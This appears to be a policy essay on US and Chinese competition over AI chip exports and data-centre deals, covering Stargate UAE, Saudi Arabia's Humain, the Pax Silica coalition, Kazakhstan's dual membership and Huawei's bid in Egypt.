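When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two countries announced a much larger project, a campus of ten square miles that would eventually have 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports an estimate by the analysts TrendForce that the first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They would fill roughly 1,400 servers, each with 72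 chips and drawing about 140 kilowatts. Chavez gives the same 100,000 for the whole first gigawatt, which is probably too low, because at TrendForce's rate a gigawatt could power five times as many.

Under a preliminary agreement, the United States would reportedly allow up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips into the Emirates each year. G42 would get 100,000, and the other 400,000 would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for their own data centres there. This split matters to the case for supply because it would leave four-fifths of the chips with operators that answer to American law. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require logs, audits and access for American inspectors. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reports that the Emirati government has also promised to invest in American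 AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing.

The chips for Stargate were slow to arrive. In October 2025, five months after the announcement, Washington had not yet authorised them, and the negotiators had not settled the detailed security conditions. In November the Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what TrendForce's estimate implies for the first 200 megawatts. In May 2026, according to Wccftech, the Emirati embassy in Washington said that the first batch had arrived and more were on the way, but gave no numbers.

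Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page that the research institute updated on 18 November 2026, still puts the running capacity at zero. Epoch projects the following:

| Date | Power | Computing, in H100 equivalents | Cumulative capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

The computing rises eightfold while the power rises fivefold, presumably because Epoch expects the later chips to do more work per watt. These are estimates, and the latest satellite image behind them, from November 2025, shows two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of more. Epoch judged their progress by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, whose opening was delayed by more than a year. A G42 spokesperson quoted in Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the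 first 200 megawatts, but G42 had no confirmed dates for the rest of the gigawatt or the wider campus.

Even the first stage would be large by the standards of earlier American policy. The first 200 megawatts would hold five times the computing power in the AI Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a second-tier country, and the full gigawatt about forty times as much.

G42's case supports the claim that American chips can draw a host away from Chinese suppliers. G42 gave up Huawei while it was seeking American technology, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. But G42 wanted to host computing on a scale no Chinese supplier could have equipped, and it had the money to pay for it. A health ministry that needs a few hundred chips has less reason to change suppliers to please Washington.

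### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia made similar purchases with fewer visible conditions. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, announced two separate arrangements in May 2025. It would invest with AWS, Amazon's cloud company, in an "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion, where AWS would run the cloud service. Humain would also buy Nvidia chips for its own data centres, beginning with 18,000 GB300s for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. By TrendForce's measure, those chips would draw about 35 megawatts, a small part of the site's planned capacity. Humain hopes to process 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

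Chavez compared the Gulf deals as they stood in October 2025:

| Deal | Who runs the computing | Security arrangement beyond export law |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft | Contract between the companies, with penalties |
| Stargate UAE | American companies, as planned | Broad partnership between the governments, details unsettled |
| AWS and Humain | AWS runs the cloud, Humain its own models | None disclosed |
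| Nvidia and Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

The Commerce Department's November 2025 approval gave Humain the same ceiling as G42, 35,000 GB300s. Humain had not publicly broken with a Chinese supplier as G42 had, which suggests that approval depends on more than the conditions a host accepts. Chavez attributes the uneven terms mostly to how closely American officials were involved in each deal. Several agencies and members of Congress scrutinised Microsoft's investment in G42, while the Saudi arrangements drew less attention.

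### Whether anyone can check the conditions

Chavez favours the Gulf partnerships but gives many of the best reasons to doubt them. A promise to exclude Chinese customers means little unless somebody can see who the customers are. Microsoft can see who uses the servers it runs, but in a data centre run by Humain, the American government depends on the terms of a licence and on Humain's records.

No American agency has the job of monitoring how foreign operators use exported AI systems. The 2025 executive order assigned a group of officials to coordinate diplomacy and finance for AI exports, but not to supervise how the exports are used. In 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data-centre operators in advance, with audits and regular reports, but a year later the agency appeared not to have approved any company in the Gulf. The government's main remedy is therefore to revoke a licence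 after something has gone wrong, when the chips are already in place. Revocation would also hurt the American companies that had invested there, and a host may reasonably doubt that Washington would do it.

Larger sites are harder to check. Chavez describes what he calls *drift*, in which an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, some extra cooling and another building. Each step complies with the rules, and none is large enough to trigger a new review. After several rounds, the operator has a far bigger facility than the one American officials assessed. A government can also change how it uses the computing without moving any chips. If Saudi Arabia trains national models in its own data centres, it will decide what data the models use and who may use them.

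American companies can also come to depend on the host countries. Gulf money helps to finance American AI companies, which may then lobby Washington on behalf of their investors or give Gulf orders priority over American ones. Once OpenAI relies on a gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, closing that site would hurt OpenAI as well as the Emirates. Washington would still have the leverage that Carnegie wants it to hold, but it would be harder to use.

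Defenders of the deals reply that refusing them would be worse. Chavez accepts that some technology will leak from any overseas site, but argues that leaving the market to China would harm the United States more. Whether they are right depends on what the host could get from China. In 2025 no Chinese company could have equipped a 5-gigawatt campus, so the alternative to a loosely supervised American project of that size was probably a much smaller project. But a Chinese company could plausibly supply a modest public data centre, and a few thousand American chips pose little danger even if some of the conditions fail. The case for supply is therefore strongest for small orders, although the administration has focused mostly on enormous ones.

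Chavez proposes published rules that would tie a country's access to American chips to its alignment with the United States, its intended use of the chips, the quality of its institutions and the size of the project. Close allies would get the chips by default. A country with weak institutions would get them only if it accepted outside audits, monitoring of the systems as they run, and direct contractual control by the American supplier. These rules would answer some of the objections, but they would slow sales. Chavez warns that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu do not wait for American officials to decide, and a host may prefer a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

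### The poorer customers

Carnegie's main complaint is that American policy has concentrated on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships". Carnegie would focus instead on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, large countries where demand for computing is likely to grow and American companies already have some business. It proposes data centres tied to specific public services, such as health care and education, because those governments care more about their own economic problems than about American warnings against Chinese technology.

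The difficulty is finance, because a quick licence is of little use to a government that cannot afford the chips, and the Chinese price advantage matters most to buyers with small budgets. Carnegie also observed that the Trump administration, in its first months, dismantled many of the institutions through which the United States had competed in poorer countries. The exports programme organises the sellers and refers them to lenders, but it has no large fund of its own to offer a ministry in Nairobi, so it does not replace those institutions.

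Other American policies have made the offer less attractive. Brazil and Indonesia, two of Carnegie's five countries, are among the places where the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips. Local companies now face more paperwork than when Carnegie wrote, at least until Washington approves their orders.

### The threat to tax American data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the same week the Commerce Department released that rule, Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He told reporters at the White House that "China will take all of them", and acknowledged that he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate, date or list of companies, and that he said his administration would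 not allow a proposed data centre in Finland. He was apparently referring to Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finnish AI infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, which cites a BBC report. A tax could also affect Meta's and Anthropic's plans in Canada.

Two days later, Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he had not talked to the president about the policy. He guessed that Trump wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with chips, since American companies now have most of theirs made in Taiwan. He also suggested that foreign customers could use computing in the United States remotely, according to the Taiwanese report *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*, from NOWnews.

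Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, disagreed on the same television programme. He argued that most data centres provide everyday cloud services, which have to be near their users, and that a company cannot serve Helsinki from New Jersey, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. He was more open to keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* notes that some governments require companies to keep their citizens' data inside the country, which is a legal obstacle to Bessent's suggestion.

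By 24 November Trump had not acted on his threat to tax data centres abroad, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens 'huge tax' on data centers abroad*. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump did not name any existing authority he might use instead. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Companies could not easily bring their projects home either, because voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in the same article.

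The proposed tax undermines the American offer even if it never becomes law, because the offer depends on American companies being willing and able to build abroad. Under the preliminary Emirati agreement, 400,000 of each year's 500,000 chips would go to such companies. Taxing those companies would make it cheaper for a host to own the data centre itself and buy only the chips. G42, which owns the Stargate site, might escape the tax, and so might Humain for the data centres it plans to run. If so, the tax would fall most heavily on the arrangements that give the United States the most control.

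It also conflicts with the November 2026 rule, which encourages hosts to rely on American operators by exempting American companies. Within days, Trump proposed penalising those operators for being in the host countries.

A narrower tax, only on training advanced models, would not apply to a cloud data centre in Helsinki. It could still damage the Emirati project, which appeals to Abu Dhabi because it involves hosting computing for a leading developer.

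Hosts have to decide before they know which version, if any, will come into force. Indian data centres had about 1,575 megawatts of capacity in August 2026, and the government expects nearly 8,000 megawatts by 2030, according to Mint's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US firms building data centres abroad*. The country has some $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion over four years. Indian officials who plan around that money now have a reason to keep another supplier available, and Carnegie's argument about the cost of switching is a reason to do so early.

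## The case for making countries choose one coalition

Keeping a second supplier available is prudent for a host country, but some US State Department officials think a country that does so should lose its place among America's partners. They object to governments belonging to both *Pax Silica*, the US-led coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, and the *World AI Cooperation Organization*, which China launched in July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), one official told Reuters that it was "difficult to see" how a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to advance a competing one.

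Part of the worry is that a partner with Chinese projects may pass on sensitive information, deliberately or not. Partners who build data centres together and invest in each other's companies learn things that a rival would like to know. This is a better reason to be careful about who works in a particular data centre than to object to a country's membership in a rival coalition, because sending a diplomat to a meeting in Shanghai does not give China access to the hardware. Chinese contractors inside an American-supplied data centre would be a problem whatever agreements the host country had signed, and the Gulf deals address that risk through contracts and licences.

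The stronger argument is that coalition members rely on one another. Suppose Japanese manufacturers agree to pay more for minerals refined outside China so that new refineries have enough customers to survive. Each member that keeps buying cheaper Chinese minerals makes those refineries more likely to fail and leaves the other members to pay for them. The United States also wants new mineral suppliers in case China cuts off exports, and a supplier that Beijing can pressure offers little protection against that.

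### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, recruited countries that had something to contribute. Before the first summit, he said he had chosen them for reasons ranging from their chip companies to mineral resources, Free Malaysia Today reported. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* adds that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar bring energy and capital.

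The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025. India joined in February 2026. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and the European Union joined around a second summit in June, according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories as of August. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement but has not formally signed.

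The Pax Silica Declaration imposes almost no obligations. In the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories mostly "encourage", "support" and "seek" things. In the passage closest to hosting, they see value in helping one another enforce their "respective policies" against outsiders who might gain improper access to, or control over, important technology and infrastructure, which leaves each government with its own policies. The text does not mention China or rival coalitions and has no procedure for expelling anyone. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes it as a declaration of intent, not a binding treaty. At the launch, the State Department called the coalition "not about isolating others", as quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax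 Silica with allies*.

The signatories also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but the concrete benefits are smaller. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March 2026, and the coalition's main project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Split equally among the other 24 signatories, the fund would give each about $10 million. In June Helberg added a training programme with Stanford University and $50 million for Pax Pass, which checks cargo in advance so that trusted shipments move faster through Panama, according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which is sympathetic to the coalition, finds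 few tangible outcomes so far and warns that a lack of clear benefits for partners will undercut the effort.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a looser document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. They included Pax Silica members and other countries that wanted to align their AI cooperation with Washington. The text, which the Japanese Foreign Ministry reproduces, has three priorities: regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and private investment in data centres and computing. The signatories "plan to deepen" their cooperation and will "explore opportunities" to export AI systems jointly.

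The statement does not oblige signatories to stay out of a Chinese organisation, but it repeatedly calls for "trusted" networks, chips and models without defining the word. American officials can argue that a country which also joins China's organisation is no longer trusted, although nobody asked the signatories to agree to that reading in June.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed both American documents in June. On 16 July it joined 28 other governments in signing the founding agreement of China's organisation. In mid-August Reuters reported seeing a draft State Department letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning that a country would lose its place in the American coalition if it joined the competing one. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Without naming China, it urged governments to "choose deliberately"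 and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether anyone would revise it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", and does not appear to have since confirmed sending the letter. Governments have read about the letter, so it may have had some of its effect even if the department never sent it.

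Kazakhstan still belonged to both coalitions on 22 October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, and it has continued to do business with American companies. On 2 October the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and its partners signed an initial agreement to build a data centre with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The data centre is part of a planned $10 billion complex in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The Kazakh AI minister expects the complex to have 100,000 advanced processors, with the first 186 megawatts coming into service in 2027. Kazakhstan has also kept expanding its cooperation with China, according to Eurasianet's *Central Asia Resists US Pressure To Choose Sides In AI Race*. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that in July Kazakhstan offered to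 host the Chinese organisation's first meeting and its Central Asian office.

### Alignment clauses in trade agreements

The United States has also used a trade agreement to ask for alignment more firmly. In October 2025 it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia that includes a chapter on economic and national security. When the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia is supposed to adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. The chapter also covers cooperation on export controls. If a new trade deal between Malaysia and another country jeopardises essential American interests, the United States may terminate this agreement and restore its earlier tariff.

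Tariffs are a more serious penalty than exclusion from Pax Silica because they also hurt exporters with no connection to the coalition. But the termination clause concerns trade deals, so joining an AI organisation would probably not trigger it. The threat also weakened considerably in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them.

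### When a threat of exclusion works

The draft letter threatens to take away the benefits of a club. Economists call something a *club good* if members can share it without using it up and can exclude outsiders. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers already describe Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

Let *V* be the value of what Washington would take away from a country that stayed in both coalitions, *p* the probability that it would carry out the threat, and *C* the value of what the country would lose by leaving the Chinese one. The country should leave the Chinese coalition only if *pV* is greater than *C*. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the American benefits at stake have to be worth more than four times what it would lose with China. A government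 that doubts the threat also has little reason to leave Pax Silica voluntarily, because it can stay in both and wait to see whether anyone expels it. That would explain Kazakhstan's behaviour fairly well.

*V* includes only benefits that depend on membership, and access to American chips, the most valuable benefit, does not seem to. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s. According to RUSI, the first was delayed by a wait for an American export licence. That was long before Pax Silica existed. BIS issues the licences, and companies such as Firebird decide where to invest. If the State Department could persuade BIS to refuse chips to countries in both coalitions, *V* would rise from a share of a modest fund to something like the value of the whole Ekibastuz project. But the draft, as Reuters described it, threatened only exclusion from the coalition.

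Membership has not guaranteed access to chips either. Singapore was a founding signatory, and on 15 November 2026 it signed a further Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Four days later, the November 2026 rule put it among the five countries that need a licence for advanced chips. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow a proposed American data centre in Finland, which is also a member. Governments in eastern Europe seem to have foreseen the problem. Startmag reports that they asked for guarantees on chip supplies before the European Union joined.

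Washington has also weakened its own credibility by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in the same week as the first Pax Silica summit. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the decision out of line with the stakes outlined at the summit.

### What a mineral-rich state stands to gain and lose

For a country such as Kazakhstan, the options look roughly like this:

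| Choice | Main gains | Main losses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both coalitions | Investment from both sides and a voice in both sets of rules | Expulsion from Pax Silica, and perhaps slower chip licences |
| Pax Silica only | Safer access to American chips and coalition projects | A public break with China and a lost say in its organisation |
| China's organisation only | Chinese goodwill and influence as a founder | Coalition projects, and possibly American chips and investment |

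The third choice is probably the worst for Kazakhstan, because China would find it hard to replace the processors planned for Ekibastuz. It is harder to decide between staying in both coalitions and choosing Pax Silica alone.

The comparison is less favourable to Washington when it includes minerals as well as chips. China has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity for refining rare earths and making permanent magnets from them, while Malaysia, in second place, has 4 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures that Free Malaysia Today cites. A country that mines rare earths may have nowhere but China to send them. Kazakhstan hopes that Pax Silica will bring investment in processing at home, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), and a refinery would be worth much more to it than quicker cargo checks in Panama. But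 its quarrel with Beijing would start immediately, years before a refinery could open.

Leaving China's organisation might do Kazakhstan less harm than its officials fear. China buys minerals because its factories need them, and it could keep buying them from a non-member. But leaving would cause considerable embarrassment. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph in Shanghai and opened his speech in Mandarin. Leaving a few months later would mean publicly backing down under American pressure.

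The minerals also give Kazakhstan some protection. Washington recruited it largely for its reserves, and the coalition would lose a supplier it wanted if it expelled the country. The countries with the most to offer can therefore most safely doubt the threat of expulsion. A small state with no minerals or chip industry would be easier to expel, but expelling it would achieve little.

### Whether an ultimatum drives countries away

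Critics say that forcing a choice will drive away countries that might otherwise have leaned towards Washington. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that a take-it-or-leave-it demand was "doomed" because countries want room to make their own choices. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the positions of Brazil and Indonesia support his point. Both have signed the founding agreement of China's organisation, and both are on the list of countries that Carnegie wanted Washington to court. If joining Pax Silica means leaving that organisation, they have a good reason not to apply.

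The best reply is that the letter's effect on other countries may matter more than its effect on Kazakhstan. Reuters knew of no other country that had joined both coalitions. The letter would press Kazakhstan to change course, but it would only deter nearly all the other recipients from joining both, so they could comply by doing nothing. Washington might accept annoying one government to keep thirty others from following it. If a coalition tolerates double membership, its more committed members may also stop making sacrifices for it.

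This reply works only if Washington is willing to act against Kazakhstan. The other recipients can see that Kazakhstan has stayed in both coalitions and is still negotiating for American processors. The warning becomes less believable each month, and sending a letter now that is then ignored might do more damage than not sending one.

Washington could instead reserve the valuable benefits for members that accept stricter commitments, and it may have started doing so. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November agree to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) They also plan five working groups, including one on security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*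 (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany or the Netherlands, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

An inner group like this lets Washington reward cooperation without expelling anyone, and lets countries move closer to the US without publicly renouncing China. The group still needs to offer benefits that outsiders cannot get, most obviously chips. It also may not settle the question of double membership. Reuters and RUSI describe Kazakhstan as the only country in both coalitions, but the Astana Times lists Qatar among the founders of China's organisation. Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, so if the newspaper is right, Washington's inner group includes a country that would have been told to choose under the draft letter.

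## Beijing's case and the pressure it applies

China has not publicly asked any country to leave Pax Silica, and its officials say countries should be free, as a matter of principle, to work with both sides. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, and called on governments to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that buy their AI.

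The Foreign Ministry made the same argument about the November 2026 rule a day after its release. Spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's "normal trade and technological cooperation with other countries", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He called the rule economic coercion and *long-arm jurisdiction*, the ministry's usual term for applying one country's law to people and companies in another.

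China's complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. When a Malaysian operator rents servers to ByteDance, neither company is American and the deal may be legal in Malaysia. Washington's claim depends on where the chips were designed. China's argument is stronger for Ascend chips, because the United States is threatening penalties over a Chinese company's sale of a Chinese product. It is weaker for new Nvidia chips, because a seller may reasonably attach conditions to what it sells, as China does with its minerals.

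Chinese commentators also argue that an American-led bloc would leave everybody worse off. Li Yong, the trade scholar who called the American ultimatum doomed, told the Global Times that it could produce two sets of AI standards and two separate markets for applications. A small country would then have to pay for both or lose access to one.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The intergovernmental body has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).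 The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, which gave the organisation some standing but did not make it a UN body.

According to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), the founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Brazil, Serbia, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Cuba. Russia, Belarus and Cuba are under American sanctions, which may partly explain why the State Department dislikes its partners joining.

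Alongside the new organisation, China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It has also promised to set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and to give 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A flood warning could save many lives in a country that has no such system. But the training amounts to only 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world, and none of the promises includes chips. Like Pax Silica, the organisation gives its members little computing power.

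Chinese companies offer something more useful in *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was on show at the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing. CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) argues that many countries may find China's offer more compelling than America's. This makes sense for models, because a ministry can keep using one it has downloaded if its relations with Beijing deteriorate, whereas an American company can cut off a customer of its cloud service. But Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights, and the ministry still needs chips, which will often be Nvidia's.

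### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt is the best-documented test of whether China can supply the chips as well. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had answered an Egyptian government tender with a plan to build AI data centres in twelve months. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models. Another 600 chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, would run finished models in two separate clusters. If Egypt accepts, the deal would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Huawei had spent more than a year approaching buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia without completing a sale.

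The 2,008 chips would be roughly as capable as a few hundred of Nvidia's best. The November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent up to about that much computing to Chinese companies without a licence.

The bid covers much more than chips. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese maker of speech-recognition and surveillance software, have both been on the Entity List since 2019. They proposed tools that would use a national population database to help recognise vehicles and people, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), an Arabic version of Bloomberg's report. The tools would feed a platform that shows an entire city on one screen. One slide in the 102-page presentation included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples. The data centres would also serve the Egyptian armed forces.

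Neither side has published a price. The nearest comparison is a plan by Cassava, an African technology company that Nvidia backs, to install 12,000 graphics processors in five countries, including Egypt. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026) puts the cost at up to $720 million with supporting infrastructure, or about $60,000 per chip. At that rate, Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost about $120 million. This estimate is rough because Ascend chips may be cheaper and the bid also includes the surveillance software. If a few hundred Nvidia chips can do the same work, an American bidder might supply the computing for $20 million to $30 million.

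So cost is probably not what keeps American companies away. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that they had never treated Egypt as a target market. Egypt has only about 15 to 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to EnterpriseAM's *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake* (2026). An Egyptian executive quoted there says that a 20-megawatt AI data centre costs $600 million or more, and that developers need customers to get a loan but can't get customers until the building is finished. A government tender solves part of this problem because it provides a customer before the data centre is built.

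Currency is a further difficulty. Egyptian banks can lend pounds for the building, but the imported equipment must be paid for in dollars. A Chinese state bank could lend against Huawei's equipment, as such banks have done elsewhere, though nobody has disclosed a loan for this project. Egypt would still have to repay any such loan from revenue that is mostly in pounds.

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival one. Washington had two obvious sources of leverage. Chips bound for Egypt have needed an American licence since 2023, so it could approve them quickly or attach conditions. It had also warned that using certain Ascend chips could bring legal penalties, though it is not clear that officials raised this with Cairo. Egypt also receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which AGC Communication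 News' *EGITTO. Il Cairo è il terreno di scontro tra USA e Cina* contrasts with Huawei's low prices and long presence in the country. No report suggests that Washington threatened the aid.

Xi arrived in Cairo on 1 September, his first visit in a decade, and the two governments signed a declaration on cloud computing, data centres, chips and AI. During the visit, Egyptian officials met an alliance of American data-centre developers and the company Heka Data to discuss a separate project, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. The newspaper found no public evidence that the State Department's three companies had agreed to take part, or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats the American response as a rival offer and, in the headline, as the winner. But neither Cairo nor Huawei appears to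 have announced a decision on the tender.

Huawei's bid has already helped Egypt by attracting attention from Washington that Egypt had not received before. Egypt may also have other ways to get American chips, such as through Cassava, which plans to put about 3,000 of its processors in South Africa first. If Cassava divides the rest equally among the other four countries, Egypt will get about 2,250, which is more than Huawei offered, and they will probably be more powerful.

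### Dependence, surveillance and debt

Critics of the Egyptian bid, such as Adeli (2026) in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, worry that the government will come to rely on Huawei for software, maintenance, security and later generations of hardware. Beijing replies that China shares its models and trains local engineers, while the United States withholds technology to keep its lead. This reply is convincing for the models but less so for a population registry running on Ascend chips, which would tie Egypt to Huawei much as Carnegie hopes to tie hosts to American suppliers.

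Beijing has directly answered one version of the surveillance charge, which is that Chinese companies could pass a host country's data to Chinese intelligence. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. The Chinese government and the African Union's leadership denied it. Beijing says it has never asked a company to hand over data held abroad in violation of local law. Its 2020 Global Data Security Initiative opposes secret back doors in equipment and any demand that companies store foreign data in their home country.

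These assurances are hard to test because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work and hosts cannot see what Chinese officials ask of Huawei in private. Chinese officials can fairly point out that American intelligence agencies have also spied through American technology companies, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013. This gives hosts reason to distrust suppliers from both countries.

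The second version concerns what the host government does to its own citizens. The Egyptian authorities would be buying the ability to track people, and they could misuse it without help from Chinese intelligence. Beijing's principle of non-interference implies that how Egypt uses the technology is Egypt's own business. Critics find the absence of conditions alarming because it leaves a government free to use the technology as it likes, and a government may find it attractive for the same reason. It is not clear whether an American bid would restrict such uses.

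China's Foreign Ministry calls the "debt trap" a Western invention. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said in 2023 that multilateral institutions and commercial creditors held nearly three quarters of Africa's external debt. The economist Deborah Brautigam and her colleagues found no case of China seizing an African asset over an unpaid loan. The Egyptian project would be tiny compared with the country's external debt of more than $150 billion.

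Even a small loan can leave a poor country paying for a data centre that works badly or goes unused. Papua New Guinea borrowed about $53 million from China's Export-Import Bank for a data centre that Huawei built. An Australian-funded report, obtained by the press in 2020, found that the centre's firewalls were out of date and that it had fallen into disrepair because there was too little money to run it. Huawei said that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

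### China's response to the November 2026 rule

Beijing objects to coercion but has threatened it in return. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry responded to the new American rule with "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and asked for talks. The ministry said China would "take countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the ministry did not specify the measures.

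The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, and China did not retaliate at the summit. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two leaders agreed to draft an action plan for stable relations, and Xi said they should manage disagreements to keep conflicts from escalating. When Washington put Megaspeed and an Alibaba unit on the Entity List four days later, Beijing again promised "necessary measures" without naming any.

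Beijing has reasons to wait before retaliating. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Chinese officials see Trump as their best option because other members of his administration are driving the new controls. The US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and retaliation could end it early. Chinese chip makers may also profit from the rule. Shares in SMIC, the largest, rose as much as 9 per cent the day after the rule's release, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

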